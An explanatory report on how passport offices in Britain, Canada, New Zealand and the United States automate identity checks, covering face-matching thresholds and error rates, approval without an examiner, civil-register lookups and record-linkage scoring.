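# Automated passport issuance: face matching, record checks and the removal of human review

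## What a passport office checks and where software decides

A passport is a travel document in which a state vouches for the holder's identity and nationality. A passport office has to verify both before issuing one, and traditionally an official has done this by reading a form, certificates and a photograph. Passport offices now use software for part of this work, comparing the new photo with photos on file and the applicant's details with government records.

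An examiner is the passport officer who checks and decides an application. When a check fails or gives an unclear result, the software sends the application to an examiner, which is called a referral. When every check passes, some offices, including Britain's, let the software grant the passport without an examiner looking at the application. This is called automatic approval. According to HM Passport Office's *Confirming identity checks* (2026), the instructions for British examiners, the processing system completes some applications without an examiner and creates a task only when one has to step in.

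### The questions behind an application

A passport office checks four things in every application: whether the applicant is who they claim to be, whether they are a national, whether there is a reason to refuse, and whether the photo is usable.

Establishing identity takes the most work. The British government's *How to check someone's identity (1.0) pre-release* defines a claimed identity as a set of details such as a name, a date of birth and an address. These details can all be true and still belong to somebody other than the applicant. In its guide to evidence of identity, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2018), the United Nations agency that sets passport standards, therefore asks an office to establish that the identity exists, that its owner is still alive, that the applicant is that owner, that nobody else on the office's files has claimed it, and that the applicant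 uses it in daily life. A birth register can help show that the identity exists, and a death register can help show whether its owner is alive, though registers often miss people who die abroad. Neither register connects the record to the applicant, so an office also needs a face, an interview or somebody who knows the applicant. Both examiners and software establish identity only to a degree of confidence. ICAO concedes that no office can prove it with certainty, since a process strict enough to do so would cost far more than it was worth.

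Passport offices determine nationality mostly by applying the law to records of where the applicant was born, who the parents were and any naturalisation. Some of this can be done by looking up existing files. For example, British examiners may accept a parent's passport number instead of proof of the parent's nationality, provided the office's own files confirm the parent's identity and British nationality.

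Reasons to refuse a passport include suspected fraud, a court order, or missing consent for a child's application. Offices keep a watchlist of names and faces that should stop or at least slow an application, and software can check every applicant against it.

### Why a renewal is easier than a first passport

When an adult applies for a first passport, the office has no earlier passport photo to compare with the new one. In ICAO's example of an imaginary passport office, staff interview every applicant who has no previous passport. ICAO warns that a well-prepared fraudster will know everything on the application form, so the interviewer needs to ask questions whose answers are harder to find. British examiners may also ask for a referee or, in difficult cases, labelled family photos.

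Children's identities are hard to verify because a child's face changes quickly, so an old photo is weaker evidence, and a baby has no job, bank account or voting record to show that the identity is in use. Offices rely instead on documents that link the child to a parent, whose identity may then need checking too. Examiners also have to consider whether the child is at risk, which they can't determine by comparing photos.

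A change of name breaks the link between the new application and the old record, so the applicant has to prove the connection. HM Passport Office's *Names* (2025) normally requires evidence of how the name changed and evidence that the person uses the new name for all official purposes. If Linda Crickle marries John Wood, a marriage certificate is enough for her to become Linda Crickle-Wood, but if the couple combine their names into Cricklewood, she needs a deed or similar document and proof that she uses the name. For a child, the office asks for the consent of everyone with parental responsibility. British software does the easier part of this work. It detects when the name on the application differs from the name in the old passport, even if the applicant has not declared a change, and creates a task. An examiner then reads the document and decides.

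An adult renewal with unchanged details avoids most of this. The office already holds a photo, a name, a date and place of birth, and its own earlier decision that the person was a national. It mainly has to establish whether the applicant is the same person and whether anything has happened since, and software can address both questions by comparing records. ICAO recommends that offices rely at renewal on a strong check made at the first application, and assign their staff to riskier cases.

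A renewal carries forward any mistake made when the first passport was issued. If an impostor obtained the original passport, the photo on file is the impostor's, and even a perfectly accurate comparison will match it to the impostor's new photo. ICAO says that an office relying on its photo database would normally search all of it for duplicates before doing so, to find people who already hold passports under two names. Without that search, a match shows that the applicant is the person in the old photo but provides little evidence that the old record was correct.

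### How face matching works

The software first finds the face in the picture and locates landmarks such as the eyes, so that it can crop and straighten the image. This is one reason passport photo rules are so strict. The software then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Current systems do this with a neural network trained on many photos of many people, so that templates from photos of the same person tend to be more alike than templates from photos of different people. The individual numbers rarely correspond to features a person would name, such as the width of the nose.

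The software next compares two templates and produces a single similarity score. The score is not a probability, so 80 does not mean an 80% chance that the photos show the same person, and one supplier's 80 may not mean the same as another's. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software treats the two photos as the same person. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), a programme in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition algorithms, describes this as a choice for the office deploying the software, which sets the threshold according to how many wrong matches it can tolerate.

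The software makes a false match when it treats photos of two different people as showing the same person, and a false non-match when it treats two photos of one person as showing different people. In an invented example, an office tests its software on ten pairs of photos. Five pairs show the same person and score 95, 90, 83, 71 and 62. The low scores might come from a large change in weight or a badly lit booth. The other five pairs show different people and score 76, 64, 49, 37 and 22. The pair scoring 76 might be sisters.

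| Threshold | False matches (of 5) | False non-matches (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 0 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 0 | 2 |
| 92 | 0 | 4 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 stops both false matches, but two honest people no longer get a smooth renewal. Raising it to 92 fails two more and prevents no further false matches. No setting gets all ten right, because the sisters score higher than two of the genuine pairs. Only better software or better photos would change that. This is why Patrick Grother, who ran NIST's tests, says in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that one percentage cannot express an algorithm's accuracy. A supplier who quotes a single percentage has left out either the other kind of error or the threshold.

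NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) give a sense of what a rule-maker might require, though they cover American online identity services and not passports. They require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. At a false non-match rate of 1 in 100, a million honest renewals would produce 10,000 false non-matches. The false match rate is a share of impostors, not of all applications, so at 1 in 10,000, one impostor in 10,000 would get through. That assumes the impostor resembles the victim no more than the different-person pairs in the test resemble each other, but a fraudster who can choose whose passport to renew has good reason to pick a lookalike.

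The same threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups of people. NIST found in 2017 that false match rates varied with ethnicity, age and sex. Its 2025 guidelines require one fixed threshold, ruling out a separate one for each group as unworkable. Error rates for any group must be no more than 25% worse than for the population as a whole.

### One photo against one, or against millions

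A one-to-one comparison tests whether two photos show the same person. For a renewal, the British system compares the new photo with the one on the old passport's record, which it finds using the passport number from the application. A one-to-many search compares one photo with a whole database or watchlist, to find the same face under another name. The British system also compares each new photo with those on its watchlist. Guidance from the Home Office (2026), the British interior ministry, sets out how staff handle other teams' requests for searches of the full passport and immigration photo databases.

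At a given threshold, searching a larger database produces more false matches. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 per comparison, a search through a million photos would return about a hundred wrong people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) therefore uses separate error measures for searches, the false positive and false negative identification rates, which depend on both the threshold and the number of people in the database. The 2025 guidelines allow at most one search in 1,000 to produce a wrong hit, which requires a much higher threshold than a one-to-one comparison would. Offices can also have the software rank the most likely candidates, without a threshold, for an examiner to review. In an older report, NIST contrasts this with "lights-out" identification, where no person reviews the results and the threshold has to be high.

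Who benefits from an error also differs between the two uses. In a one-to-one comparison at renewal, a false match helps an impostor and a false non-match delays an honest applicant. In a search for duplicates or a check against the watchlist, a false match casts suspicion on an honest applicant and a false non-match lets a fraudster through.

### An acceptable picture is not a matching face

Passport software uses a photo-quality check to determine whether a picture is acceptable and face matching to determine whether it shows the right person. Press reports often confuse these two checks, though they are largely unrelated.

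HM Passport Office's *Photo standards (accessible)* (2026) describes the British quality check, which looks at the photo's size, contrast, focus and brightness, and at the applicant's distance from the camera, eye position and head tilt. The check does not need another photo for comparison. An online applicant whose photo fails can take another or override the result and give a reason. An override creates a task for an examiner. A failed check, such as a warning that the applicant's eyes appear shut, therefore does not mean that the system has found an identity mismatch or refused a passport.

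A photo can pass the quality check and still show the wrong person. If the system has created no photo task, examiners should normally leave the photo alone, but HM Passport Office lists exceptions, including a photo that is upside down, a face mask, and a photo that plainly shows someone other than the applicant, such as a sibling. Examiners can apply these exceptions only if they open the application for some other reason. Under automatic approval nobody opens it, so the face match has to catch the sibling, and the case of the sisters at 76 suggests it may not.

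The checks affect each other. HM Passport Office rejects wide smiles and frowns partly because an expression that changes the shape of the face can prevent the system from measuring it accurately. A lax quality check therefore tends to lead to more false non-matches later.

### Four meanings of "automated"

Officials and journalists use "automated" for arrangements that leave very different amounts of work to people. In the least automated, software only advises. An examiner opens every application, sees the results of the photo comparison and the birth record check, and decides. In other offices, the software also sorts applications. It sends straightforward ones to a fast queue and unusual ones to specialists, or flags the parts that need the examiner's attention. A person still makes each decision, but the examiner may spend very little time on a case in the fast queue, so the sorting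 can affect the outcome.

Software that approves but never refuses is a larger step. It grants passports to applicants who clear every check and sends everyone else to an examiner, who can still approve them. The British instructions work this way. A case that clears the automatic checks can proceed without human review, while a warning or an unclear result becomes an examiner's task or a referral for investigation. Software that both approves and refuses removes the examiner from refusals as well. NIST's 2025 guidelines forbid one version of this. If a one-to-many search finds someone's face under another name, a person must review the result before the service can turn them away because of it. NIST gives the example of twins.

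With an approve-only design, a false non-match at worst delays an application rather than causing a refusal, as long as the examiner who reviews the case decides correctly. The design doesn't protect against a false match at renewal, which leads to a passport being issued without human review.

### Who pays for a mistake

A wrong approval harms the person whose identity the fraudster has stolen, who may not find out for years. It also harms other countries, because the document is real. ICAO observes that as states made passports harder to forge, fraudsters turned to obtaining genuine ones by deception, and that border officers are less likely to detect these because they pass electronic tests of authenticity. If the passport is for a child, the victims may be the child and a parent who never consented. When HM Passport Office finds that it has issued a passport in a child's new name without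 everyone's consent, it writes to the applicant, who still has the passport, to ask for it back within two weeks, then sends up to two reminders.

A wrong referral delays an honest applicant, who may miss a journey, and takes up an examiner's time. A wrong refusal does more harm, since for many people a passport is also their main proof of identity at home. The harm from either error depends on how quickly a person reviews the case. During the pandemic, American states used face checks for unemployment benefits, and EPIC, a privacy campaign group, describes claimants waiting for hours in online queues for a human referee after the automated check had failed.

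## What passport offices say their systems approve without an examiner

Britain and Canada let software approve some adult renewals, and New Zealand's passport office describes a process that appears to work the same way. In the documents that explain these systems, none of the three offices says what share of its passports it issues this way. In the United States an employee still looks at the photo on every online renewal. Most of the evidence comes from documents the offices wrote to instruct staff, brief ministers, justify spending or reassure applicants.

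### One British renewal

Suppose a man in Leeds is renewing his passport, and his name and other details have not changed. He fills in the online form and uploads a photo, and software checks the photo and shows him whether it is acceptable. His application then goes to Digital Application Processing (DAP), which HM Passport Office built to replace its older system.

DAP compares his new photo with the one on record for his last passport and with photos on the watchlist. It also checks the application against the watchlist and passport records. HM Passport Office's instructions to examiners on identity checks do not give the order in which DAP does all this or the threshold it uses for the photos.

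If DAP creates no task for an examiner, nobody may need to open the application. In its current instructions, from May 2026, HM Passport Office says only that DAP "will process some applications without an examiner carrying out any interventions", meaning checks of any kind. It doesn't specify which applications. The man in Leeds is a likely candidate, because the Home Office has named straightforward renewals as the applications it most wants to automate from end to end. A first-time applicant who needs an interview probably isn't one, because DAP creates an interview task that an examiner has to complete last.

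If the photo comparison had led to a task, the examiner would have had more to work with than the software did. Examiners can search passport records by hand, check a name against the watchlist, ask the tax authority to confirm information, contact a referee or call the applicant in. Examiners who suspect fraud refer the case for investigation and write a note explaining why. They also record what they did and decided in cases that raise no concern. HM Passport Office gives no comparable account of the record DAP keeps when it approves a renewal by itself, although an investigator would depend on that record if the man in Leeds later turned out to be somebody else.

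A clear result from DAP can also be misleading, because a search may miss an applicant who is on the watchlist if their details are in the wrong form. For applications from abroad, DAP doesn't check the foreign postcode, and HM Passport Office warns examiners that an automatic watchlist check may fail to show a full match, depending on the postcode and phone number. The May 2026 revision changed this part of the instructions to explain when examiners must do additional checks. The warning helps only if an examiner looks at the application. HM Passport Office does not say whether DAP can approve applications from abroad without an examiner, so the gap may have no effect on automatic approvals.

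### How far the British rollout has gone

The British government publishes a summary for Parliament when a department's accounting officer, the senior official answerable for its spending, has assessed and agreed a major project. The Home Office has published two for the passport programme, which began in 2016: *HM Passport Office (HMPO) Transformation Programme Accounting Officer Assessment* (2022) and *Passport Transformation Programme Accounting Officer Assessment* (2024).

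In 2022 the Home Office reported that DAP was processing around 70% of passport applications. In 2024 it reported that DAP was processing around 95% of passport application types. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of applications and the second is a share of types. A system that handles 95% of types could still lack a common one. Some of the applications in the 2022 figure may also not have been processed entirely on DAP, because staff at that time were part-processing some cases there and finishing them in the old system.

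Neither figure measures automatic approval. An application counts as a DAP application even if an examiner reads every page on screen, so the 95% figure for British passports does not show what share software decides.

The Home Office used the same phrase in 2022 and 2024: "a significant proportion of the assessment of adult renewal applications now fully automated". This could mean that software does the whole assessment for many renewals, or that it does much of the assessment for every renewal and leaves the rest to a person. The staff instructions support the first reading for at least some applications. Neither reading gives a percentage, and the phrase stayed the same while the rest of the paragraph changed, so it's impossible to tell whether the share rose between the two years.

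In these assessments, an accounting officer has to decide whether a project is lawful, proper, feasible and worth the money. Independent reviewers rated how confident they were that the programme would be finished. They gave it a red rating in July 2022, partly because support for the live service kept pulling developers away from new features, and an amber one in April 2024. The Home Office does not rate, in either document, how well DAP tells a genuine applicant from an impostor.

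### Canada's conditions for an automated renewal

Canada has published clearer rules. The Government of Canada announced its renewal tool on 25 April 2024 in *Automation to help process adult passport renewal applications* (2024). The tool handles routine adult renewals. It checks that the application matches the information on file from the last passport and that there is no restriction or other reason to deny a passport. If either check fails, the application goes to an examiner. Examiners also decide every first application, every child's application and every complex file. Only they can refuse, cancel or revoke a passport, so the tool, like Britain's, can approve applications but not refuse them.

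Face recognition is a separate system, which the passport programme has used since 2010. According to the Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports*, the system compares the new photo with photos from past applications to confirm that the applicant is the person who held the earlier passport. It also looks for people who have applied for several passports, or who aren't allowed one because of a court order or another rule. If the photo doesn't match, an examiner reviews the application, so a match is in effect one more condition for automatic approval of a routine renewal. The government describes the face system as making no decisions, and the system doesn't itself grant or refuse passports.

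The same government page says the tool "does not replace a passport officer". IRCC (2024), the federal immigration department, which runs the passport programme, was blunter in a briefing for a new deputy minister. It wrote that automation would let renewals go through "without staff intervention before being printed and mailed to clients". Both statements can be true if replacing an officer means abolishing the post, but for each renewal that meets the conditions, the tool does the work an examiner used to do. The 2024 briefing described a plan. A year later, IRCC (2025) told its incoming minister that it had finished deploying automated decision-making across the offices that serve applicants inside Canada and expected to replace the older system abroad by 2027.

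Of the figures published in these countries, one in that second briefing comes closest to a share of applications approved without an examiner. IRCC wrote that automated decisions on adult renewals had "reduced processing requirements for approximately 35% across all application types". This may mean that about 35% of all applications now need less work from staff, or that the total work has fallen by about 35%. If it means that 35% of all applications skip the examiner, around 70% of renewals would be approved automatically, because IRCC put renewals at roughly half of its intake. But an application that needs less processing may still need some, and IRCC does not call the figure an approval rate.

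Counter staff may have handled a renewal even if it was approved automatically. IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* for its case system describes TEMPO, a tool that counter staff use to check a form for completeness, scan the documents and send everything on electronically. When a clerk enters the old passport number, TEMPO looks it up and shows the details of the expired passport. Unlike in an online renewal, a clerk at the counter sees the form and whoever brought it in, and might notice that the photo shows a different person.

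### Canada's impact assessment

Canadian departments assess automated decision systems with a scored questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The tool weights each answer by how much risk it adds or removes. The answers produce a raw impact score, which measures the risks of the automation, and a mitigation score, which measures how well the department manages them.

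The Government of Canada said the assessment of the renewal tool had found "little to no impact on Canadians" and adequate protection for privacy and security. Neither that statement nor the listing on the Open Government Portal, the federal catalogue of official data, gives a score, though the listing offers the detailed results as a file. A description of the same dataset by IRCC (2022) shows that a companion study looked for unintended effects in how the system sorts applicants, with gender, age and the official language of the application among its keywords. Without the assessment's two scores, a reader of the public notices can't tell whether the assessors thought the tool carried little risk to begin with or was risky but well controlled.

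"Little to no impact" is plausible for honest applicants, because the tool can't refuse anyone. It is less obviously true for a person whose identity an impostor has stolen. The effect on that person depends on how often the tool approves impostors whom an examiner would have stopped, and the government's notices contain no estimate of this.

The government also argues that the tool and the examiners apply the same rules, and the Home Office similarly says that its programme leaves the criteria for a British passport unchanged. This is a good answer to concerns about eligibility, but it doesn't settle whether software and people are equally able to notice when somebody breaks a rule, for example by submitting a sibling's photo.

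IRCC expressed greater concern in a separate study of the online application channel. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) Summary* lists five medium to high risks, including the risk that someone other than the applicant would submit an incorrect or fraudulent application. To address that risk, IRCC listed face recognition, a review of court restrictions, a check of its central index and a "System Quality Assurance" check, which the summary does not explain. It also asked for references it could verify, and encouraged applicants to complete their own forms and protect their personal information. This advice may help people avoid the bogus form-filling services that IRCC was also worried about, but it will do little to deter an impostor.

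### Canada's online channel

Canada began accepting passport renewals online some months after it announced the automation tool, but applying online does not determine whether an examiner reviews the application. A paper renewal can qualify for automatic approval once a clerk has scanned it, and an online renewal can still go to an examiner. During the first limited release, IRCC's own passport branch did the initial processing of online renewals.

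The channel grew slowly. Between the soft launch on 11 December 2024 and the end of March 2025, the office printed 3,232 passports for people who applied this way, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). IRCC at first took ten applications a day, according to CIC News (2026), an immigration news site. IRCC's *PACP* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, put the total at over 27,000 by the end of September 2025. The department had hoped to open the channel to all renewal clients by the end of that year, but it was still raising the daily limit in March 2026, when the limit reached 1,500. It removed the limit on 28 July 2026, the day the Government of Canada's *Canada expands online passport renewal to all eligible adults* (2026) announced the change.

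The conditions for applying online screen out most of the cases that make identity hard to establish. Daily Hive's *Canada quietly boosts online passport renewal capacity ahead of summer travel* (2026) lists them. Applicants must live in Canada, be renewing their own passport, and have been at least 16 when they applied for the old one. Their name, date and place of birth, and gender identifier must be unchanged. The old passport must have expired or be within six months of expiring, and the office must have issued it in the last 15 years. The 15-year limit is fairly generous, because the software may be comparing the new photo with one that is 15 years old or slightly older.

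CIC News reports that the government expects 4.6 million passport applications this year, about 60% of them renewals, and that up to two million could qualify for the online channel. These figures show how many applications could now reach the office without a clerk having seen the applicant, but none of them is a count of automatic approvals.

### New Zealand's list of checks

In April 2024, *Passport processing automation checks* (Lee, 2024) asked New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs for the kind of figures that Britain and Canada leave out. It requested a complete list of the automated checks on a passport application, a short explanation of each, the number of applications that had failed each check in the past year, and the number that had passed them all.

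The Department of Internal Affairs withheld both the list and the counts. Its reply, *Request for information regarding New Zealand passports* (2024), relies on section 9(2)(k) of the Official Information Act, which protects information that people could use for improper gain or advantage. The department accepted that the public had an interest in knowing what the checks were for and supplied a summary, which is still better organised than anything in the British or Canadian documents.

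An application starts in a system called KIWI, whose first tests check for information that is missing or needs correcting. Another test ensures that supporting documents are assessed. The department lists this test under "manual assessment", so an application with documents presumably goes to a person. KIWI also tests identity, covering nearly the same points as ICAO's guide, from whether the claimed identity exists to whether the applicant has links to it. The last group of tests covers entitlement to a New Zealand travel document.

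Partway through, the application leaves KIWI for the Identity Proofing Service, which has three objectives:

- **Unique:** the service searches the department's registers for an earlier application by the same person. If it finds one, the department confirms that the applicant owns that identity and records any changes, such as a new name.
- **Exists:** the service compares the applicant's details with official sources, including the civil and citizenship registers.
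- **Bind:** the service connects those details to a living person, through something the applicant knows, something they have or something they are, such as their face.

The method used for the last step depends on the applicant's age, whether the department holds a photo it trusts, and whether the person applied on paper or applied online and took a liveness test. A liveness test checks that the camera is filming a live person and not a picture or a recording. The department may also bring in a referee. The application then returns to KIWI for the remaining tests. A third system, KEA, handles the final steps before printing and runs no automated tests.

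Each test an application fails creates an "exception", which an examiner has to check. The test then either runs again or closes, and the application can't move on until every exception is resolved. The Department of Internal Affairs never says outright that an application with no exceptions is printed without an examiner seeing it, but its term for the arrangement, "exception-based processing", is hard to understand in any other way.

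The department gave one reason for withholding everything, but that reason is much stronger for some of the information than for the rest. With a full list of tests, a fraudster would know what to prepare for. Counts for each test might help a little, by showing which ones rarely stop anybody. It's difficult to see what a fraudster would gain from the total number of applications that passed every test, and New Zealanders could have used that total to estimate how many passports their government issues without an examiner's involvement.

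### The United States

The American system uses a person for a step that the British and Canadian systems can complete without one. An applicant renewing online uploads a digital photo, a tool checks the basic image requirements, and a State Department employee reviews the photo after the application is submitted. The department also looks for AI editing and other digital changes. This account of the American process comes from *US passport photo plan points to new layer of remote biometric verification*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update.

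Software may still help establish who the applicant is when an employee reviews the photo. As Biometric Update describes it, the online system exists mainly to check whether a photo meets the rules for passport photos, and an employee could do that without comparing the applicant's face with anything. The State Department also has its own face recognition. In 2018 it said that the contractor Idemia was screening passport and visa applicants for it, with about 360 million face templates on file.

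In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a larger change, saying that people would be able to make almost the whole passport application online. They would take a photo at home with a phone or computer camera, and the department would "verify the facial ID" in real time. He appears to have meant a one-to-one comparison with the photo on the applicant's passport record. He expected to introduce it "in a few months when it's ready". He didn't say whether first-time applicants or children would qualify, or how the department would tell a live face from a replayed or synthetic video. When Biometric Update reported the plan, the department had published no test results, security design or updated privacy assessment for it, and no contract award naming a supplier for the new feature.

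The department could add a live face check to the employee's existing review or use it to replace that review, and the announcement, as reported, leaves this open. The check would also move the US away from Canada's practice, which requires a commercial photographer to take every passport photo, including the digital file that applicants upload for an online renewal. Biometric Update points out that an office with no control over how people take their photos is more vulnerable to manipulated ones, such as a morph, which blends two people's faces and may match both.

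### What the four countries disclose

| | What software can approve alone | What a person always handles | Face comparison | Published share of automatic approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Some" applications, probably adult renewals for the most part | Anything for which DAP creates a task | New photo against the last passport and the watchlist | None, only "a significant proportion" of renewal assessment |
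| Canada | Routine adult renewals that meet every condition | First passports, children's passports, complex files and all refusals | New photo against photos from past applications | None, only an unclear figure of 35% |
| New Zealand | Apparently, applications with no exceptions | Every failed check | Varies with age, application route and the photo on file | None, because the department withheld the counts |
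| United States | No automatic approval described | The photo on every online renewal | Recognition system in use, with a real-time check planned in July 2026 | None |

The share of applications approved without an examiner is probably the easiest missing figure to supply. DAP creates a task whenever an examiner has to act, and KIWI records an exception whenever a test fails, so both offices could presumably count the applications with no task or exception. The other missing figures matter more. No office in these documents gives the threshold for its photo comparison or its rates of false matches and false non-matches. Offices have some reason to keep a threshold private, since it would give an impostor an idea of how close a lookalike has to be. An error rate is much less useful to an impostor, and without one nobody outside the office can judge whether the threshold is sensible.

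Offices can learn about false non-matches from their ordinary work, because those cases go to examiners, who can record that the two photos showed the same person. Wrong approvals produce no such record. The office may discover one years later, when the real owner of the identity applies or the police arrest the impostor, or it may never discover it. To estimate how many there are, an office would have to have people thoroughly investigate a random sample of automatic approvals. None of the four offices describes doing this in the documents about its system, though Canada's unexplained quality assurance check might be something similar.

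About 2.8 million of Canada's expected 4.6 million applications, or 60 per cent, are renewals. If software approved all of them, about 2,800 passports a year would go to the wrong people at an error rate of one in a thousand, and about three at a rate of one in a million. The Canadian government's statements about its tool in these documents are consistent with either error rate.

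## Checking life events and residency against government records

A passport office needs documents or another agency's records to establish where a child was born, who the parents are, whether the owner of an old passport has died or where somebody lives now. A photo comparison at renewal can only show that the applicant looks like the previous holder. Life-event verification means confirming a birth, death, marriage or similar event against the civil register, a state's official record of such events, instead of a paper certificate. A residency check uses documents, or tax, benefit or travel records, to establish where a person lives.

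### Looking up a birth in England and Wales

The General Register Office keeps the central register for England and Wales. Officials in several departments can look up its entries electronically through the Life Events Verification (LEV) service. According to HM Passport Office's *Privacy information notice* (2024), LEV covers civil partnerships, and births, marriages and deaths registered in England and Wales after 2009. A child whose birth was registered in 2010 turns 16 this year, so with that limit LEV can confirm almost no adult's birth, which rules out most passport applicants.

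HM Passport Office may be able to look further back than other departments. The register office's records of births and deaths begin in 1837, and the government's *Consultation Stage Impact Assessment for Civil Registration power* says that the Identity Documents Act 2010 lets the passport office verify such information when it processes an application. The instructions to passport examiners mention LEV for births in England and Wales but don't give a starting year.

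The Digital Economy Act register, the government's public list of data-sharing agreements, shows what an official gets back from a lookup. *The sharing of Life Events Verification (LEV) birth data* (2024) lists what the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), receives: the child's names, sex, and date and place of birth; the mother's name, place of birth, maiden name and any previous married name; the father's name and place of birth; and who registered the birth, where and when. HMRC keeps none of this after the check. For deaths, the details listed in *Immigration Enforcement and Registrar General* include the dead person's sex, date of birth and address, and the date of death. Neither listing sets out what the official must enter to find the right record.

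HM Passport Office lists Life Event Verification (LEV) among the tools an examiner uses to verify a document, not among the automatic checks run by its processing system, DAP. None of its instructions shows that DAP consults the register by itself. An automatic lookup is technically possible, since the Home Office's *Life Event Verification* page offers LEV as an API, which lets one program query another. The instructions are written for examiners, so they might omit a check that runs in the background.

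For an adult renewal, a missing birth lookup matters little because the birth hasn't changed since the last passport, but a missing death lookup matters more because an impostor could try to renew a dead person's passport. The passport office's own files may offer some protection. HM Passport Office's *Dealing with customer documents* (2022) says that a death certificate may be used to cancel a dead holder's passport, and DAP would presumably detect an attempt to renew a passport that the office had already cancelled. If nobody had reported the death to the passport office, DAP would have to identify the impostor by the face.

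New Zealand's published account describes more automation. The Department of Internal Affairs issues passports and also holds the civil and citizenship registers that its Identity Proofing Service consults. This makes automation easier but can't fully explain the difference, because HM Passport Office also runs civil registration in England and Wales. British law, however, keeps the two sets of records separate. The Home Office is responsible for passport data and the Registrar General for the register, and the passport office needs the 2010 Act to check one against the other. Britain may also have left the lookup to examiners because LEV covers only a short period.

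### Births and names that a lookup can miss

An examiner most needs Life Event Verification (LEV) when the applicant has not sent a full birth certificate, which names the parents. HM Passport Office's *Birth registration* (2026) says the examiner may be able to check the register instead if the birth took place in England or Wales. In 2022 the passport office could sometimes accept a short certificate if the application qualified for an LEV check. Scotland and Northern Ireland keep their own registers, so applicants born there need a certificate from the authorities there.

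Births abroad are even harder to check. Some countries don't require parents to register a birth, and in others the fee is too high, the office is too far away or the records were lost in a war. Other countries have stopped issuing paper certificates. HM Passport Office's *Dealing with customer documents* (2025) tells examiners to verify a digital certificate on an official website that the passport office has approved, and never through the certificate's QR code. The guidance doesn't explain the ban, but a forger could easily print a QR code that links to a fake website.

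An honest applicant may have no birth record. An adult whose birth in England or Wales went unregistered has to get a "no trace" letter, in which the register office confirms that it has searched and found nothing. The applicant also gathers school, medical or baptismal records from as close to the birth as possible, and a team leader decides on the balance of probabilities. Software that treated a failed lookup as proof of fraud would wrongly flag these people as fraudulent, whereas a referral sends them to somebody who can weigh the other evidence.

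A successful lookup may still mislead if the child was adopted, because a British birth certificate doesn't show a later adoption. An examiner who relied on the birth entry alone could therefore mistake the birth parents for the people entitled to consent to a passport. HM Passport Office's *Date of birth* lets examiners accept an adoption certificate instead of a birth certificate as evidence of age, but the published description of LEV doesn't list adoptions among its events.

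Names cause problems more often, because a birth entry records a person's original name and most later changes are never added to it. A correction to an English or Welsh entry adds a note in the margin and leaves the original wording in place. An entry can also contain forenames that the parents added within a year of registering the birth, which the child may never use. Scotland lets people record later changes in the register. From the age of 16, a person can record one change of forename and three of surname, with at least five years between surname changes, and the new certificate shows the old name beside the new one. That would make a Scottish name change much easier to trace than an English one.

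England, Wales and Northern Ireland have just moved further from the Scottish arrangement. Parents who marry after registering a birth have to register it again, and they used to be able to change the child's surname at the same time. Registrars stopped making that change on 13 July 2026, according to the update history of HM Passport Office's *Birth registration* (2024), so parents now need a deed. More children will now have one surname on the birth register and another in their passport, linked only by the deed.

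HM Passport Office has also limited its reliance on its own older records. Since September 2026, it has accepted a parent's passport number in place of nationality documents only if the number belongs to a digital or biometric passport. If the number belongs to an older type of passport, the family has to send the documents.

### Deciding whether two records describe one person

All these lookups depend on record linkage, the matching of entries in different databases that may belong to the same person. When two databases share a reliable personal number, the software can simply compare the numbers. Otherwise it has to compare names, dates and places, which may be misspelt, out of date or common to many people.

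The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published what became the standard method in 1969. For each field, such as surname, the method needs two probabilities. One, usually called *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when the two records really do belong to one person. It falls short of 1 because of typing errors and name changes. The other, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, which depends mostly on how common the value is. The method turns these into a weight for agreement and a weight for disagreement:

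- **Agreement:** log₂(*m* ÷ *u*)
- **Disagreement:** log₂((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*))

The total score is the sum of the weights for all the fields. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same person.

In an invented register, surnames agree in 95% of true pairs and 0.1% of false ones. Agreement on surname is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950 times as likely in a true pair, which gives a weight of +9.9. Disagreement is 0.05 ÷ 0.999, or about a twentieth, as likely, which gives −4.3. Dates of birth agree in 97% of true pairs and one in 20,000 false pairs, so agreement has a weight of +14.2 and disagreement −5.1. Adding the weights for the two fields gives four possible totals.

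| | Surname agrees | Surname differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Date of birth agrees** | 24.1 | 9.9 |
| **Date of birth differs** | 4.8 | −9.4 |

A larger register requires a higher total. If the register holds a million people and one of them is the applicant, the odds that any particular entry is the applicant's start at about 1 to a million and must double about 20 times to become even. An entry scoring 24.1 is therefore probably the applicant's, at odds of about 18 to 1.

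Now suppose the applicant was born Sarah Jones, married and applies as Sarah Patel. Her birth entry is still under Jones, so it matches her application on date of birth but not on surname. The true match's score drops from 24.1 to 9.9, and the odds become about 1,000 to 1 against it. In a register of that size, about 50 other people share her date of birth and have a surname other than Patel. Their entries score the same as hers on these two fields, so no cut-off can separate her entry from theirs.

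Comparing more fields can still establish the match. If her forename and place of birth also agree, the forename adds 6.6 (with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01) and the place of birth adds 6.5 (with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01), bringing the total back up to 23.0. Asking for previous names is simpler, because the software can then compare Jones with Jones. The mother's maiden name and previous married name in an LEV birth record similarly help an examiner connect a child to a mother who has since changed her name.

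The single figure of 0.95 also averages bachelors, who rarely change their surnames, with newly married women, who often do. If half of newly married women took a new surname, the right disagreement weight for them would be only −1.0, and the standard weight of −4.3 would penalise them for an ordinary event. A system that uses one set of weights for everybody will refer these women more often than men, even if nobody intended it to.

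Twins produce the opposite error, a false match. Adding up the weights treats each field as independent evidence, but twins share a surname, a birthday and usually a birthplace because they were born to the same parents at the same time. When only the forename differs, one twin's application scores 26.3 against the other's birth entry, which is higher than the 23.0 that the married woman's application scores against her own.

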